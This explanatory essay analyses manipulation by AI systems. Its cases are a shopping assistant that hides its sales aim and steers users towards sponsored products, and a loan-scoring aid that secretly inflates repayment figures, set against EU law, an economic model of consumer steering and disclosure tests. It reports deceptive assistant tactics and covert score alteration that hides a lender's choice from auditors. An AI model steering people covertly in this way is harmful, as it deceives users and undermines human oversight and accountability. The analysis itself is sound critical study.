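Suppose a company offered Sabour and colleagues' shopping assistant to the public, and a lender used the aid that shows a loan manager a 94 percent chance of repayment when the applicant's true chance is 80 percent.

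| Element | Shopping assistant with a hidden aim | Loan score raised from 80 to 94 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably present: it conceals its aim and exploits vulnerabilities | Probably present: the displayed number is false |
| Material distortion | Probably present: harmful shifts rose from 28 to 61 percent | Probably present: the manager acts on 0.80 instead of 0.67 |
| Impaired informed decision | Probably present: users do not know what the assistant is trying to sell | Arguable: the manager ends up with an accurate belief but does not know how |
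| Significant harm | Depends on the product | Unlikely if the true estimate is sound |

The assistant's individual tactics are weaker evidence of manipulation than its overall design. The version with a list of tactics used false urgency or invented evidence in only about 7 percent of its replies about purchases. Its most common tactic, at 30 percent, was to associate the product with pleasure, which ordinary advertising also does.

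Significant harm is the hardest element to establish. An overpriced fitness tracker is unlikely to qualify, but a fraudulent medication or a subscription that a poor household cannot afford might. The prohibition would almost certainly not cover Salvi and colleagues' assistant, even though it nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored products, because buying a different e-book does not cause significant harm. EU consumer law could still apply, because it prohibits misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's purchase. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead, depending on how a seller presents it.

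The loan score could meet the harm condition if a lender that earns fees on every loan displayed 94 percent for applicants with a 50 percent chance of repaying. Many of those borrowers would default, and the article covers harm to people other than the one who was deceived.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a lender that lowers scores to cancel an officer's favouritism towards his own racial group. Some applicants would lose loans they would otherwise have received, and the Commission counts financial exclusion as a form of economic harm. But a regulator might not treat the loss of an unfair advantage as significant harm. Whether or not the ban applies, the Act classes some credit scoring as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which an officer who sees only altered scores is poorly placed to provide.

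### When steering makes consumers worse off

The legal test under the prohibition is whether a technique causes serious harm. Economists can ask whether steering leaves people better or worse off on average, even when each loss is small. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) shows that the answer depends on what the steering company knows about the consumer.

In their model, a company earns a commission on each sale and chooses one product to show a consumer. The product is worth v to the consumer, who misjudges its value by m and therefore sees only v + m. The consumer buys if the product seems good enough, without considering why the company chose it. Prices are fixed and treated as zero.

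The company may select products using information about v, about m, or about how attractive the product will seem. In Heidhues and colleagues' example, it uses information about v when it recommends the medically best treatment for a condition the consumer has been researching. It uses information about m when it offers a credit card with complicated fees to someone whose messages show that they don't understand finance. It uses information about attractiveness when it suggests tickets to a play after the consumer has bought the script.

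A simplified version shows the difference. Suppose half of all products are good, worth +4 points to the consumer, and the other half are bad. The consumer overrates a third of each kind by 12 points, underrates a third by 12 and judges the rest correctly. The consumer buys anything that seems to be worth at least zero. For 60 offers:

| How the company selects products | Good products bought | Bad products bought | Consumer's total if a bad product costs 4 | Consumer's total if a bad product costs 10 |
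|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 10 | +40 | −20 |
| By true value | 40 | 0 | +160 | +160 |
| By the consumer's mistake | 30 | 30 | 0 | −180 |
| By whether the consumer would buy | 40 | 20 | +80 | −40 |

Selecting products by the consumer's mistake does the most harm because it removes the consumer's main protection, refusing products that look bad. The company makes a sale with every offer, but the products are no better than a random selection. Selecting by whether the consumer would buy produces just as many sales, and it helps consumers whose purchases are worthwhile on average but harms those whose purchases are not.

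Steering by mistakes can also help someone who refuses too much. If the products a consumer rejects are worth having on average, the consumer benefits from being pushed to buy everything. Whether that describes many people is an empirical question, and Heidhues and colleagues think firms more often cause excessive buying, for example by hiding part of the price. They also suspect, on evidence they call suggestive, that much online steering exploits mistakes even if nobody plans it. A company that tests different ways of marketing the same product and keeps whichever sells most tends to find the one that people misjudge. If the company can also help set prices, steering by mistakes becomes worse for the consumer, while steering by true value still helps.

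The same distinction applies to the loan manager's corrected score, although this example does not fit the model exactly because the algorithm changes a number instead of choosing a product. The score is based on value if it is designed to make the manager act on the true chance of repayment, but on the manager's mistakes if it is designed to secure as many approvals as possible.

Much of the harm depends on consumers not realising that a company is steering them. In the same model, a fully rational consumer benefits when the company selects by true value or by apparent value. Under a wide range of assumptions, such a consumer benefits even from strong steering based on mistakes, because they know how much to discount what they see. This is an argument for disclosure, but Salvi and colleagues' experiment with a "Sponsored" label suggests that people do not always use the information disclosed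 to them.

### The dispute over steering professionals

The best argument for steering an officer or judge is that other people suffer from their mistakes. An applicant refused because of a manager's prejudice never agreed to it and has no reason to care whether the manager keeps their freedom of judgment. Xu and Dean give the related example of a hiring manager who ignores the company's affirmative action policy. The company has a legitimate interest in having its policy followed.

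Another argument for steering is that no presentation is neutral, but this supports choosing carefully among truthful displays more than it supports showing a false one. Even a truthful 80 percent influences the loan manager, who treats it as 67 percent, so on this argument the designer might as well choose the display that produces the best decision. The lender could try to improve the decision truthfully by showing 80 percent with a note that the manager has in the past treated such applicants as if 67 percent of them would repay. That may correct the decision less reliably, but it lets the manager understand the problem and disagree.

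Whether a false score counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective they do not know about. A secretly corrected score clearly qualifies. They also describe manipulation more generally as exploiting weaknesses in how people judge. Under that description the score is harder to classify, because the algorithm exploits the manager's distortion of probabilities to cancel it. The Commission's guidelines use both ideas, so a technique can be manipulative even when people know about it.

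The objection from authority does not depend on either definition. If the algorithm has full control, the manager's signature adds nothing to the decision. Xu and Dean describe their approach as a "soft" way to implement the algorithm's decision, one that approximates replacing the person. Keeping the manager in place lets a lender avoid defending its software, which it would have to do if it openly replaced the manager. This amounts to accountability laundering, because the manager remains answerable for a choice that the designer made.

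Suppose a rejected applicant complains. The file contains a low score and the manager's signature, but no sign that the lender lowered the score. The manager sincerely explains that the applicant was too risky and cannot give the real reason because they don't know it. An auditor who compares the decision with the score will find nothing wrong. The manager is also unlikely to go against the score, since they could face extra blame if a loan approved against the advice went bad. Recording both the original and the displayed score would make the lender accountable, but anyone who read the record would see that the lender had lowered the score.

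### Whether steering would survive disclosure

Under one proposed rule, steering is acceptable only if it would survive disclosure. This can mean that the steering would still work if the person knew about it, or that the person would accept it after learning the facts. The same steering can pass one version of the test and fail the other.

The prosecutor who designs an investigation to maximise convictions passes the first version, because the judge knows how the investigation works and still convicts. But the judge gains nothing from the investigation and might well object. The first version therefore permits some steering that gives the designer all the benefit.

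The results of the chat experiments were also mixed. About 86 percent of the shift towards sponsored books, measured from the 20 percent expected by chance, remained after disclosure. Half of the political persuasion remained, but only about a fifth of the shift in Smith and colleagues' experiment did. These figures partly reflect how clearly each disclosure explained the steering. Even with the "Sponsored" label on the screen, participants named the promoted books with an average accuracy of only 35 percent. An operator could pass the test by making its disclosure easy to ignore.

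The second version better captures what makes hidden steering objectionable, and Salvi and colleagues came close to measuring it. They explained the experiment to participants and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. In the three groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stood by their choice, but someone may like a book and still object to how they came to choose it.

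The loan manager's corrected score fails the first version if the manager makes full use of the disclosure. A manager who learns that 94 percent means 80 will convert it back and act on 67 again. The score might pass the second version, because a manager who knows that they undervalue good applicants could ask for a corrected display, much as someone who is often late might set their watch fast. Consent removes the deception, so the lender could record the correction openly. The remaining practical difficulty is that the manager has to resist converting the score back.

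An officer who favours his own racial group would not consent to a correction, so the second version forbids it. This seems wrong because it lets a prejudiced person veto protection for others. Disclosing the correction to applicants and regulators instead of the officer would avoid the veto, but it would be hard to keep the officer from finding out for long.

But the lender can also act openly. It can tell the officer it has found a pattern of favouritism, require a second opinion, or take those decisions away from him. The officer may object to any of these, but he will know what has happened, and the lender will have to answer for it. The harm to third parties therefore justifies overruling the officer more readily than it justifies deceiving him. Secret correction is easiest to defend when the harm is serious and no open remedy would work in time.
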